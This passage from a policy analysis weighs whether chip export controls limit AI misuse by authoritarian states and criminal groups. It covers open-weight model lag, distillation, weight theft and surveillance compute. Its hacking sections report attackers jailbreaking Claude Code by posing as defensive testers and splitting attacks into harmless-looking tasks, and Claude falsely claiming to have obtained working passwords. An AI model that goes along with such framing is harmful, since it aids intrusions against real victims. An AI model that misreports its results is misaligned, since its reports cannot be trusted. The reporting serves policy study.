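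| Model | Parameters | Size at 2 bytes | Size at half a byte | Hardware to hold the smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 10 H200s |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | 3 H200s |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 750 GB | 188 GB | 2 H200s |
| A 70-billion-parameter model | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1 H200 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | 1 consumer graphics card |

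These are minimum figures that assume every parameter is stored at the same precision and include no memory beyond what the parameters take up. K3's actual download is larger than the table shows, presumably because some parts of the model are stored at a higher precision.

A good gaming graphics card has 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model of 30 or 40 billion parameters at half a byte each. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for such cards match the performance of the world's best AI within a year. That measurement, from August 2025, is the latest available. If the lag is still about a year, a gaming computer can now run a model as capable as the best hosted models of late 2025.

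The best open-weight model is still impractical to run at home. In 2025, many people believed they were running DeepSeek-R1 on a Mac mini, but 爱范儿 points out that most of them were using much smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had released alongside it. Moonshot released no such smaller models with K3. Holding K3's weights alone would take at least 25 Mac minis with 64 gigabytes of memory each, and the connections between them would be too slow for comfortable use.

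Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run reduced-precision models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor what people do with them. Gomes uses this to argue against simply restricting open weights. Many people who lose supervised access to the models will turn to smuggled chips and foreign providers, and governments will know less about what they are doing.

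Running a model is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from September 2026, estimates that the cost of a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than a year and a half later, a 750-fold fall that far exceeds the average rate. Gomes cites a 2025 Epoch analysis in which prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and a Stanford estimate that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

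These figures are for a fixed level of ability, so they matter most for a fixed danger threshold.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best models are still hosted ones, so a group that depends on downloads has to wait for comparable models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this wait using the Progress Index, a combined test score from the company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

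Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved K3, on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December nobody had released a better open-weight model, so open-weight models' lag behind closed ones had grown to 93 days. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Other researchers have used different tests. Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Dborin's *Prediction* averages the lag over 18 tests, and *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with published questions from tests with secret ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch, October 2026) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) give estimates for cybersecurity.

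| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Dborin, June 2026 | Average of 18 tests | Just under 5 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with published questions | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8–10 |
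| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |

The longer lag on secret questions suggests that some open-weight models do better on public tests than in real use. Their developers may have trained them on the public questions or similar ones. For an unfamiliar task, three months is therefore probably the low end of the lag.

The general gap shows little sign of closing. It averaged three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate and four in 2026. On Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and K3 was 95. In June 2026, Dborin examined one trend line that projected a gap of zero on 3 December, but Dborin's own 18-test average showed no such trend. Raschka found a gap of 93 days on that date, though with a different index.

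The gap between open and closed models can seem to vanish partly because old tests become too easy. SemiAnalysis scored models against the best result of their era and found that DeepSeek-V3 had practically caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024. Closed models were ahead again on the harder tests that later models required.

The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed in cybersecurity. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025, before the July estimate of four to seven. In December AISI reported that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks it uses to test models' hacking ability. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, so the lag was about five months. Neither model completed the hardest network.

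Kimi improved quickly. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), K3 had completed one long simulated attack in only one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Progress was similarly fast for GLM-5.3, another Chinese model. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) count five months from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated attacks by itself, to their analysis of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells hosted models, but Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3 is only slightly longer.

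All these figures compare models that the public can use. Companies test their strongest models privately before release, and some never release them, so the leaders' advantage is larger than the figures show. Those private models matter when comparing military power. But the time between a hosted model's release and that of a comparable downloadable model better indicates how long defenders have before people can use an ability without supervision.

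The lag also depends on whether a few companies release their model weights. The best American open-weight model on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers had not released their weights, the general lag would have been nearly twice as long.

### Distillation and theft

Downloading a model is the simplest way to get one, and it lets the user change the model freely. Gomes cites AISI findings that a small amount of extra training can undo a model's safety training within minutes.

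A developer can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. DeepSeek made its small versions of R1 this way, from a larger model it owned. A distilled model can run on a desktop computer even when the original needs several data-centre chips, though it is usually weaker.

In 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese developers of querying its Claude models on a large scale to train their own models on the answers. Anthropic is a competitor with a commercial interest in stopping them. If the accusation is accurate, some of the answers used to train Chinese models were generated on chips in American data centres, and chip controls did not prevent this.

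The owner of a hosted model has some control over distillation. It can look for and close accounts that send suspiciously many questions, or hide the reasoning behind the model's answers. These measures are harder to apply when the developer doing the distilling spreads its questions over many accounts, and they can't take back answers it has already collected. They don't work against distillation from an open-weight model, which the developer can question in private.

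Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that its owner has never offered to the public. Weights of about a terabyte fit on a portable hard drive. They are also hard to keep in one place. Barnett notes that ordinary training spreads many copies across different chips and saves more along the way. A thief needs only one copy. Employees might take the weights, and even the developer might smuggle them out of a facility that a government was monitoring.

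Theft probably helps a state with a good intelligence service more than it helps a criminal group, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that companies could keep such a state out. But a stolen model doesn't necessarily spread as widely as a published one. Barnett thinks the authorities might stop a model from spreading if only a limited group had it, although they would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy. For the same reason, a government that agreed to destroy a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that it had.

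### What still takes many chips

A few chips can run a model for a few people, but running it for a whole country could take thousands or tens of thousands. At 40% of their peak speed, the rate assumed earlier for training, 16 H200s could do 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. K3 needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so they could produce at most about 30,000 tokens a second. A million simultaneous conversations, each at ten tokens a second, would take more than 300 of these systems, or over 5,000 chips. Ten million would take over 50,000 chips, as many as a large training run uses. The actual number of chips would be higher in each case, because memory speed usually limits inference before calculating speed does.

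Three days after announcing K3, Moonshot itself stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it was short of computing power, according to Yicai, the Chinese news site that published 吕's *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (2026). A company can have a leading model but too few chips to sell it widely, and a government trying to run one at a similar scale would face the same shortage.

Long tasks are expensive too. An AI agent may work for hours, producing tokens the whole time as it reads files, tries things out and corrects its mistakes. In a test described in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 developed complete attacks on a web browser, each using about $1,000 of computing. A criminal group could easily pay that once, but a thousand attempts would cost $1 million. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, a $1,000 task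 will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two, so this obstacle may not last long.

Barnett suggests that if a model becomes dangerous only when it reasons at great length before answering, the user may need a large cluster that inspectors could find. Chip controls would then still restrict the dangerous use after the weights became public. They would do little to restrict a model that is dangerous after an hour on 16 chips.

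### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can filter the training data to limit what the model learns. Filtering is meant to make the model less able to carry out certain requests. Safety training only teaches the model to refuse requests it could carry out, and a user who has the weights can undo that training.

Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, and the company removed material about cyberattacks from that training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

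| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without filtering | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Its general training in programming and long tasks probably explains this, since finding a flaw in software draws on many of the same skills as fixing one.

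A determined user could try to teach the model what Moonshot filtered out, but this takes suitable data and more hardware than running the model. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, 腾讯科技's explanation of how Moonshot trained K3, puts the data a full training system must manage at tens of terabytes, compared with 1.56 terabytes for the finished weights. Methods that adjust only a small part of a model need much less, so filtering makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out.

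A user might not need to get around one company's restrictions if they can download a rival's model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. Filtering may work better against knowledge that appears in only a few specialist texts, as in some areas of biology, than against hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Even then, every developer with a comparable model would have to filter out that knowledge before publishing the weights.

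## What do authoritarian states need for AI misuse?

Authoritarian governments don't need many advanced chips for most of the AI misuse they already engage in. Face recognition, censorship and propaganda take little computing power by current standards, and a drone can find its target with a module that costs a few hundred dollars. A shortage of chips matters more to a government that wants to watch its whole population closely or to develop AI that rivals the world's best.

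### Face recognition and protest

A face-recognition system turns each photograph into a list of a few hundred numbers, then searches its records for similar lists. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered in 2018 to cover at least 30 million people. If each face takes 512 four-byte numbers, a common format, the records take up about 61 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single H100. Processing live video from thousands of cameras takes more hardware, but many cheap chips can share that work.

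The economist Beraja and colleagues tested whether these systems help the Chinese government keep control. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and matched them by place and date with police contracts from a database of three million government purchases. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police were probably reacting to it. The police also bought more cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs.

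It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later protests, because police buy the most AI where they expect the most trouble. To get around this, the economists used 18 weather measurements to predict when each prefecture was likely to have protests, since thunder, rain and wind affect whether people go out to protest, especially when there is already unrest elsewhere in the country. They then checked whether police AI weakened the link between favourable weather and actual unrest.

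A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI weakened the link by about a quarter. A similar increase in AI and cameras together weakened it by more than half, while cameras alone had no detectable effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. That counts against the idea that the link was weaker simply because places with more AI had richer or more competent governments.

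The amount of AI each police force owned was not random, unlike the weather, and the main result is only moderately strong statistically. The data also come from news reports, so a police force that got better at hiding protests would seem to have fewer of them. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest. The researchers don't claim that China's stability is mainly due to AI. The study is reasonable evidence that face recognition helps police contain protests, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

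The police made all of these purchases before the United States restricted advanced chips in October 2022, so the controls came too late to prevent this kind of misuse. But the study can't show what effect earlier controls would have had, because Chinese companies could buy almost any chip during the years it covers.

### The companies that supplied the police

The best evidence that an earlier refusal to sell might have worked comes from an Associated Press investigation based on leaked emails, purchasing records and more than 100 interviews. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports that American companies sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance firms over 25 years. In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, on the "Golden Shield", a national policing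 and censorship system. Nvidia and Intel helped China's three largest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras. Valentin Weber, a researcher who studied these sales, told the AP that before the sales "China's capability was close to zero".

IBM says it obeyed all relevant laws and stopped working with Huadi in 2019. Nvidia says it does not work with Chinese police and that its relationships with two surveillance firms it once advertised have ended.

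American sales fell sharply from 2019, after the United States imposed sanctions over the mass detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region. By then Chinese companies had learned to build many of these products themselves, but Kang found from purchasing records that Nvidia and Intel chips remain critical to police systems.

Few companies made the technology that China's police needed in the 2000s, and the American government could have stopped most of them from selling it, but mostly didn't. The United States had banned exports of police equipment to China after the Tiananmen massacre in 1989, but the ban did not cover general-purpose technology, such as databases and servers, that police could also use. German, Japanese and South Korean companies also sold to China, though much less than American ones, and might have sold more if American companies had left the market.

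A government that wants such a system today has more suppliers to choose from. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,636 export deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. Chinese companies made 250 of the deals and American companies 215. Of the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 and the United States to 57.

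China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to established democracies, relative to its exports of other advanced technology. American exports showed no such difference. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, whereas established democracies were not. The count of deals relies mostly on public announcements, so it leaves out secret ones, and some of the systems may only manage traffic. But 36 countries export surveillance AI, so the finished product is clearly not a choke point.

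Some of the systems for sale are built for control. Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) describes leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that monitors and filters internet traffic. Geedge exported its systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. None of these countries makes advanced chips, but they don't need to because the supplier provides the hardware.

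### Censorship and propaganda

AI now does much of China's online censorship, deleting banned material within seconds. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) explain that Chinese law created a market for AI censorship tools by making companies responsible for removing forbidden content. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance developed such tools in response and sell them to smaller firms. In this case, the misuse is possible because companies obey the law.

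Ryan and colleagues found two limits that have little to do with chips. From more than 100 job advertisements for censors, they concluded that companies still need people to make cultural and political judgements. Commercial models such as DeepSeek's are also too weak in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages to monitor them well, because companies earn little from serving such small groups. Neither limit looks permanent, because companies will probably need fewer human censors as models improve, and the government is paying for special models for minority languages.

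Writing propaganda takes even less hardware. The 16-chip system that can run Kimi K3 produces at most about 30,000 tokens a second, enough for more than 50 million short posts a day at 50 tokens each. Even a tenth of that would be far more than a propaganda department could get to real readers.

The harder part of an influence operation is getting people to pay attention. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had closed the accounts of five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience by using its models. The models have improved a lot since then and may now be much more persuasive. But an operation still needs readers who pay attention and accounts that social networks don't delete, and it can't get either with more chips.

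### Watching a whole population

Cameras and keyword filters mostly help police find people they already suspect. Language models could go further by interpreting what everyone writes. The Geedge documents show researchers exploring this with models that would summarise huge volumes of intercepted data, including people's location histories. The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) describes profiles that estimate a person's "political risk" before they have done anything in public.

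Feith calls this "personalized state power" and argues that twentieth-century tyrants could only have dreamed of it. It is the strongest example for the view that the supply of chips still limits repression, because the computing required grows with the number of people watched and how closely each is watched.

To estimate roughly how much computing power mass surveillance would take, suppose a government runs a model the size of K3, which needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, on H100s at 40% of their full speed. At 2,000 tokens per person per day, the model could read about 1,500 words of each person's messages. At 100,000 tokens, it could also go through call transcripts, location records and past messages, and compare them.

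| People watched | Tokens per person per day | Model | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 dissidents | 100,000 | K3 | 60 |
| A country of 10 million | 2,000 | K3 | 120 |
| All 1.4 billion people in China | 2,000 | Small model using 3 billion parameters per token | 500 |
| All 1.4 billion people in China | 2,000 | K3 | 17,000 |
| All 1.4 billion people in China | 100,000 | Small model using 3 billion parameters per token | 24,000 |
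| All 1.4 billion people in China | 100,000 | K3 | 840,000 |

These are minimum figures, since they leave out storage, video and busy hours, and a model that writes long analyses would run more slowly. But the rows differ so much that even fairly large errors would not change the conclusion. Close monitoring of every Chinese citizen by a very capable model would take more chips than the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers have probably brought into China, and nearly all the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Companies also want those chips. Close monitoring of 100,000 dissidents by the same model would take 60 H100-equivalents.

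Governments have usually concentrated on the smaller group. Kang reports that tens of thousands of people in China live under restrictions because officials have labelled them troublemakers. In Xinjiang, officials watched nearly the whole Uyghur population. Some scored people out of 100 and deducted points for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55 or being Uyghur. The police needed a lot of data for this score but very little computing power to calculate it.

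More accurate monitoring could still make repression worse. A crude system misses careful people and wrongly flags many harmless ones. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, Chinese police would have 1.4 million false alarms to check daily. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, so police could act on more of its warnings. Defenders of chip controls are therefore right that compute affects how many people a state can watch closely. The effect is largest for a country with China's population, and small for a dictatorship of 10 million people that can obtain 120 chips.

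### Hacking

The best-known case of AI hacking by a state did not depend on Chinese chips. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese government sponsored the hackers.

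The hackers told Claude it was working for a security company on defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made things up, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

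Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let others check the account or look for the same group. Some doubted that the AI had been so independent, noting that the hackers relied on ordinary, freely available tools. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company benefits when people think its models are powerful. The figure also measures the number of tasks, not their difficulty, so it doesn't mean the hackers could have managed with a tenth of their skill.

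A state-backed group obtained the scarce input by opening accounts, which is the most important fact for the argument about access. Export controls on chips did not prevent this, because the chips stayed in data centres that Anthropic used. Anthropic's control over its hosted model allowed it to notice the activity, close the accounts and warn the victims, but only after some of the attacks had succeeded.

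A group that loses its accounts can now turn to an open-weight model that is only several months behind in hacking. Computing power then affects how many attacks the group can attempt. In tests, browser attacks with GLM-5.3 cost $1,000 each. At that price, a state could pay for 10,000 attempts with $10 million, a small sum for a national intelligence agency.

Compute matters more for the most advanced attacks. Several months can be a long time in computer security, and a state that trains the best hacking model could find weaknesses before anyone else knows to look for them. If China had as many chips as the United States, its hackers would probably have better models than they do now and could run more copies of them. Chip controls may therefore limit the quality of the best Chinese attacks, but they do much less to limit attacks on the many organisations that haven't fixed old, well-known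 weaknesses.

### Russian drones and ordinary components

Russia is a clear test of whether controls can keep small, common AI components from a determined state. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russia's V2U attack drone, which uses AI to find its own targets, carried a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. Companies use these modules in robots and cameras, and Nvidia's cheapest developer kit containing one costs $249.

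Sanctions on Russia have raised the price of export-controlled goods more than they have reduced the supply. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics and an international sanctions group, found that Russia's imports of "battlefield goods" were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. These goods include chips that Ukrainians found in Russian weapons. Economists at the Bank of Finland later found that Chinese exporters raised the prices of export-controlled goods by an average of 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for buyers elsewhere.

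Together, these findings suggest that the sanctions worked better than the import figures imply. Those figures measure spending, so higher prices can hide a fall in supply. If Russia spent 10% less and paid 87% more for each item, it would have received about half as many. This is only an illustration, because the two studies cover different goods and years.

An 87% markup still isn't enough to keep a state from building guided drones. It would raise the price of a $249 module to about $466, which adds little to the cost of a long-range drone worth tens of thousands of dollars. A buyer who needs a few thousand modules can also collect them in small lots from shops and distributors, as smugglers do with far more expensive chips. The markup is a bigger obstacle when a weapon contains hundreds of controlled parts, or when a factory needs a machine that only one company makes.

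Aiming a drone is also a fairly simple task for AI, and armies can train much smaller models for it than the ones that write software. Feith points to more ambitious uses, such as Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders in one night in 2025. Such an attack requires intelligence on where each person is, and although AI can help sort through that intelligence, somebody has to collect it first.

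### Chips for the Chinese military

The Chinese military is also trying to use language models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that in six months of 2025, the military issued dozens of purchasing documents requesting tools built on DeepSeek's models. The models are open-weight, so defence contractors can run them on their own machines.

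Some of those machines contain chips that American law forbids China to buy. According to a Reuters investigation published in The Jerusalem Post, China's military and its partners still use and seek restricted Nvidia chips, including for work on recognising targets automatically. Reuters could not tell whether they had bought the chips before the controls began. A patent or a request for bids also doesn't prove that a weapon works.

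*AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, gives a more recent example. It examined Chinese purchasing contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, often as part of large orders for many other products. It also found that some buyers hid their ties to military and intelligence bodies. Fifty-six chips are too few to train a leading model, but they might run three copies of one as large as K3 if they have as much memory as the H200.

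*Artificial Intelligence*, by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, suggests that Chinese models may prove good enough for many military and security tasks even though American chips are better. A model doesn't have to be the best in the world to translate intercepted radio messages or plan fuel deliveries.

By contrast, an army that wants a decisive advantage over the United States may need models as good as its opponent's and enough chips to run them throughout a war. Here the chip shortage does seem to limit China. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called their limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. These companies have a reason to complain, because they want Washington to relax the rules, but they also have a reason not to tell customers and investors that they lack computing power.

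The Chinese government may be worried enough to help smuggle chips. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) describes a report that the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, set up a working group under its chief, Chen Yixin, to help companies acquire advanced chips and bring them into China. The report is unproven, but if true, it suggests that the export controls are hurting China and that enforcers face a much stronger opponent than a few dishonest dealers.

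### What else holds these states back?

A government's own law often does little to restrain it. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province who sued after officials took their land. In June 2015 a judge ruled that the seizure was illegal. Weeks later police detained hundreds of human rights lawyers across the country, and officials told the Yangs that their victory was being overturned. The family now lives with more than a dozen cameras around the house.

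Organisation is a more serious obstacle. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) examined about 76,000 government notices about surveillance purchases since 2004 and found that the equipment was at best partly coordinated and its effectiveness uncertain. Local governments had bought systems that didn't work well together. In Xinjiang, police databases ran on American technology for years before officials connected them. Language models may make it easier to combine records, because they can read many formats, but someone still has to get each agency to share its data.

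States also lack some skills. Feng and Tatlow (2026), in *China's other semiconductor "spy" story*, report that the Communist Party uses its networks among Chinese people abroad to find and recruit leading chip engineers, especially in Taiwan. States need such people most in chipmaking. Police departments, by contrast, can buy face recognition as a finished product, and the lower police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found suggests that it can even save staff.

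Cost does little to limit surveillance. Among the roughly 5% of Chinese export deals with a known price, the median was $22.5 million, which most governments could afford, including many poor ones. Watching everyone closely would cost far more, at least until models become cheaper to run.

Fear of retaliation restrains authoritarian states most when an attack would hurt another powerful state. American agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside the networks of some critical infrastructure for at least five years, apparently to prepare for disruption in a crisis or war. As far as anyone knows, the hackers have not used this access to cause serious damage. The threat of retaliation is much weaker when a government mistreats its own citizens. The sanctions over Xinjiang cut some Chinese companies off from their American suppliers, but they came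 after the government had detained around a million people.

Domestic politics can also give a government reasons to hold back. Leaders in Beijing don't always trust local officials, and some researchers think the leaders tolerate news of local protests because they learn from it where officials are behaving badly. If local police suppressed every complaint, the leaders would lose that information. AI may weaken this restraint too, if it lets them learn about discontent by reading private messages instead.

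## What limits cartels and other criminal groups?

Criminal groups mostly use AI that runs on companies' servers, on a few ordinary chips or inside consumer drones, so a shortage of advanced chips hardly limits them. Lack of skill, the difficulty of collecting the proceeds and the risk of arrest seem to limit them more, though AI is making skill less important. Biological weapons also require materials and laboratory experience.

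### What is known about drug cartels

There is far more evidence about organised crime in general than about cartels. The main source on Mexico's cartels is Aguilar Antonio (2025), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence by High Risk Criminal Networks*, a study partly funded by the European Union. According to Mexico Daily Post's *CJNG and Sinaloa Cartel incorporate AI for digital crimes and logistics* (2025), the study describes cartels cloning voices to fake kidnappings, writing personalised scam messages, forging recordings to discredit rivals and officials, and using algorithms to plan drug routes around checkpoints. Latin Times adds that they plan people-smuggling routes in the same way and use face recognition when punishing people.

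The Mexico Daily Post gives no figures for the victims or money involved in any of these uses. Its account is some evidence that cartels have tried them, but it doesn't show how often cartels use them or how well they work.

One of the study's examples, in which the Sinaloa cartel broke into Mexico City's surveillance cameras and took data from an FBI official's phone, probably owed little to modern AI. The US Justice Department's inspector general dated that case to 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The cartel needed one skilled person and could afford to hire him or her. This hacker obtained the official's call and location data, then used the city's cameras to see whom the official met. The cartel used the information to intimidate potential witnesses and, in some cases, kill them.

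Mexican cartels' use of drones is much better documented, but it seems to require little AI. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* reports that cartels have used drones for scouting for more than a decade and for attacks since at least 2020. In October 2025 the Jalisco cartel flew a shop-bought drone carrying a crude bomb into a heavily guarded prosecutors' compound in Tijuana. It has also bombed parts of rural Michoacán and driven out tens of thousands of people. Cartels still struggle to hit precise targets, but Brookings considers such precision unnecessary because drones are now cheap enough to crash into whatever the pilot wants to destroy.

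Brookings expects AI to navigate swarms of smuggling drones at sea, while Mexico Daily Post says the Jalisco cartel's drone unit already uses AI for surveillance. Both could be right, since many consumer drones come with software that follows a moving person. In either case, the cartel is buying a finished product and doesn't need Nvidia's best chips.

The clearest link between drug traffickers and AI comes from Southeast Asia. AsiaNews' *Booming drug trafficking and scam centres in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime found the same networks making drugs on an industrial scale, running online frauds and laundering money. Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026) reports that, according to the UN office, criminals there use AI to write convincing messages, imitate faces and voices on live calls, and translate to target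 people in many languages at once. The office estimates that scams by groups based in the region, including scams that don't use AI, cost victims $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in 2025.

### Fraud, extortion and money laundering

Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) covers organised crime affecting the European Union, with little specific to drug cartels. Fraud is the fastest-growing type of crime it describes. Criminals use AI to pose as bank staff or police officers, and to write code and conversation scripts for their call centres. Voice bots ring huge numbers of people and pass the most promising targets to human operators.

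It's less clear how often AI runs a fraud by itself. Europol describes this as "a developing driver" in one chapter, but in another it says criminals have begun using AI agents that can carry out entire crimes with little or no human help. Interpol estimates that fraud took more than $442 billion from the world economy in 2025 and that AI makes it 4.5 times as profitable, according to Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026). AI may account for less of the extra profit than this estimate implies, because the groups that adopt it first are probably the best organised and would have earned more anyway.

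Money laundering has the least evidence of AI use. Europol mostly describes cryptocurrency services that mix many people's coins together, and automated exchanges that quickly convert money from one currency to another. Drug traffickers were among the users of Cryptomixer, a mixing service that relied on ordinary software. It handled more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin between 2016 and November 2025, when police shut it down.

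AI companies can describe individual cases in more detail because they can see how people use their hosted models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacker had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude looked for weak points in their networks, collected passwords and helped decide which files to take. It then analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The hacker threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and some demands exceeded $500,000.

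Anthropic closed the hacker's accounts, built a tool to detect similar behaviour and gave technical details to the authorities. It didn't say how much the victims had paid. The company stopped the hacker only after several attacks had succeeded, as in the Chinese espionage case three months later.

The same report described a seller in Britain who used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The seller offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the hardest parts without Claude. Anthropic banned the account but did not say what damage the buyers had done. Neither case involved a known cartel, but both show how a hosted model can replace skilled accomplices, who are hard to find and might talk to the police.

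### Do chips limit any of this?

Fraud needs very little computing power. Suppose a scam centre runs a thousand text conversations at once, at ten tokens a second each, on a small open-weight model that uses 3 billion parameters per token. This would take 6 × 10^13 operations a second, about 15% of what one H100 can do at 40% of its full speed. Memory limits would raise the requirement, but a few gaming cards might still be enough. The centre could run the same conversations on a model as large as Kimi K3 with about a third of the capacity of a 16-chip system.

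Most criminals don't need to own chips. Chan notes in *AI risks from non-state actors* that a few hundred dollars buys access to models that can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Europol reports that fraudsters often rely on public models they have "jailbroken", or tricked into ignoring their safety rules. Other criminals sell specially adapted models on the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their identity.

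Hacking can take more computing, but a browser attack in tests with GLM-5.3 cost $1,000, far less than a ransom of $500,000. Even if only one attempt in a hundred led to such a payment, the criminal would earn five times the total computing cost. Chip controls may delay some criminals' access to the best hacking models by slowing the developers who release open-weight models, but they don't stop criminals from running models that are already public.

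### Accounts, skill and the police

A company that hosts a model can refuse a criminal far more easily than a chipmaker can, but the criminal can easily open another account. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians who ran about 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that each hold many phone cards, with 40,000 cards in total. Customers used the phone numbers to pass the checks that online services make at sign-up, and according to Europol they opened more than 49 million accounts this way.

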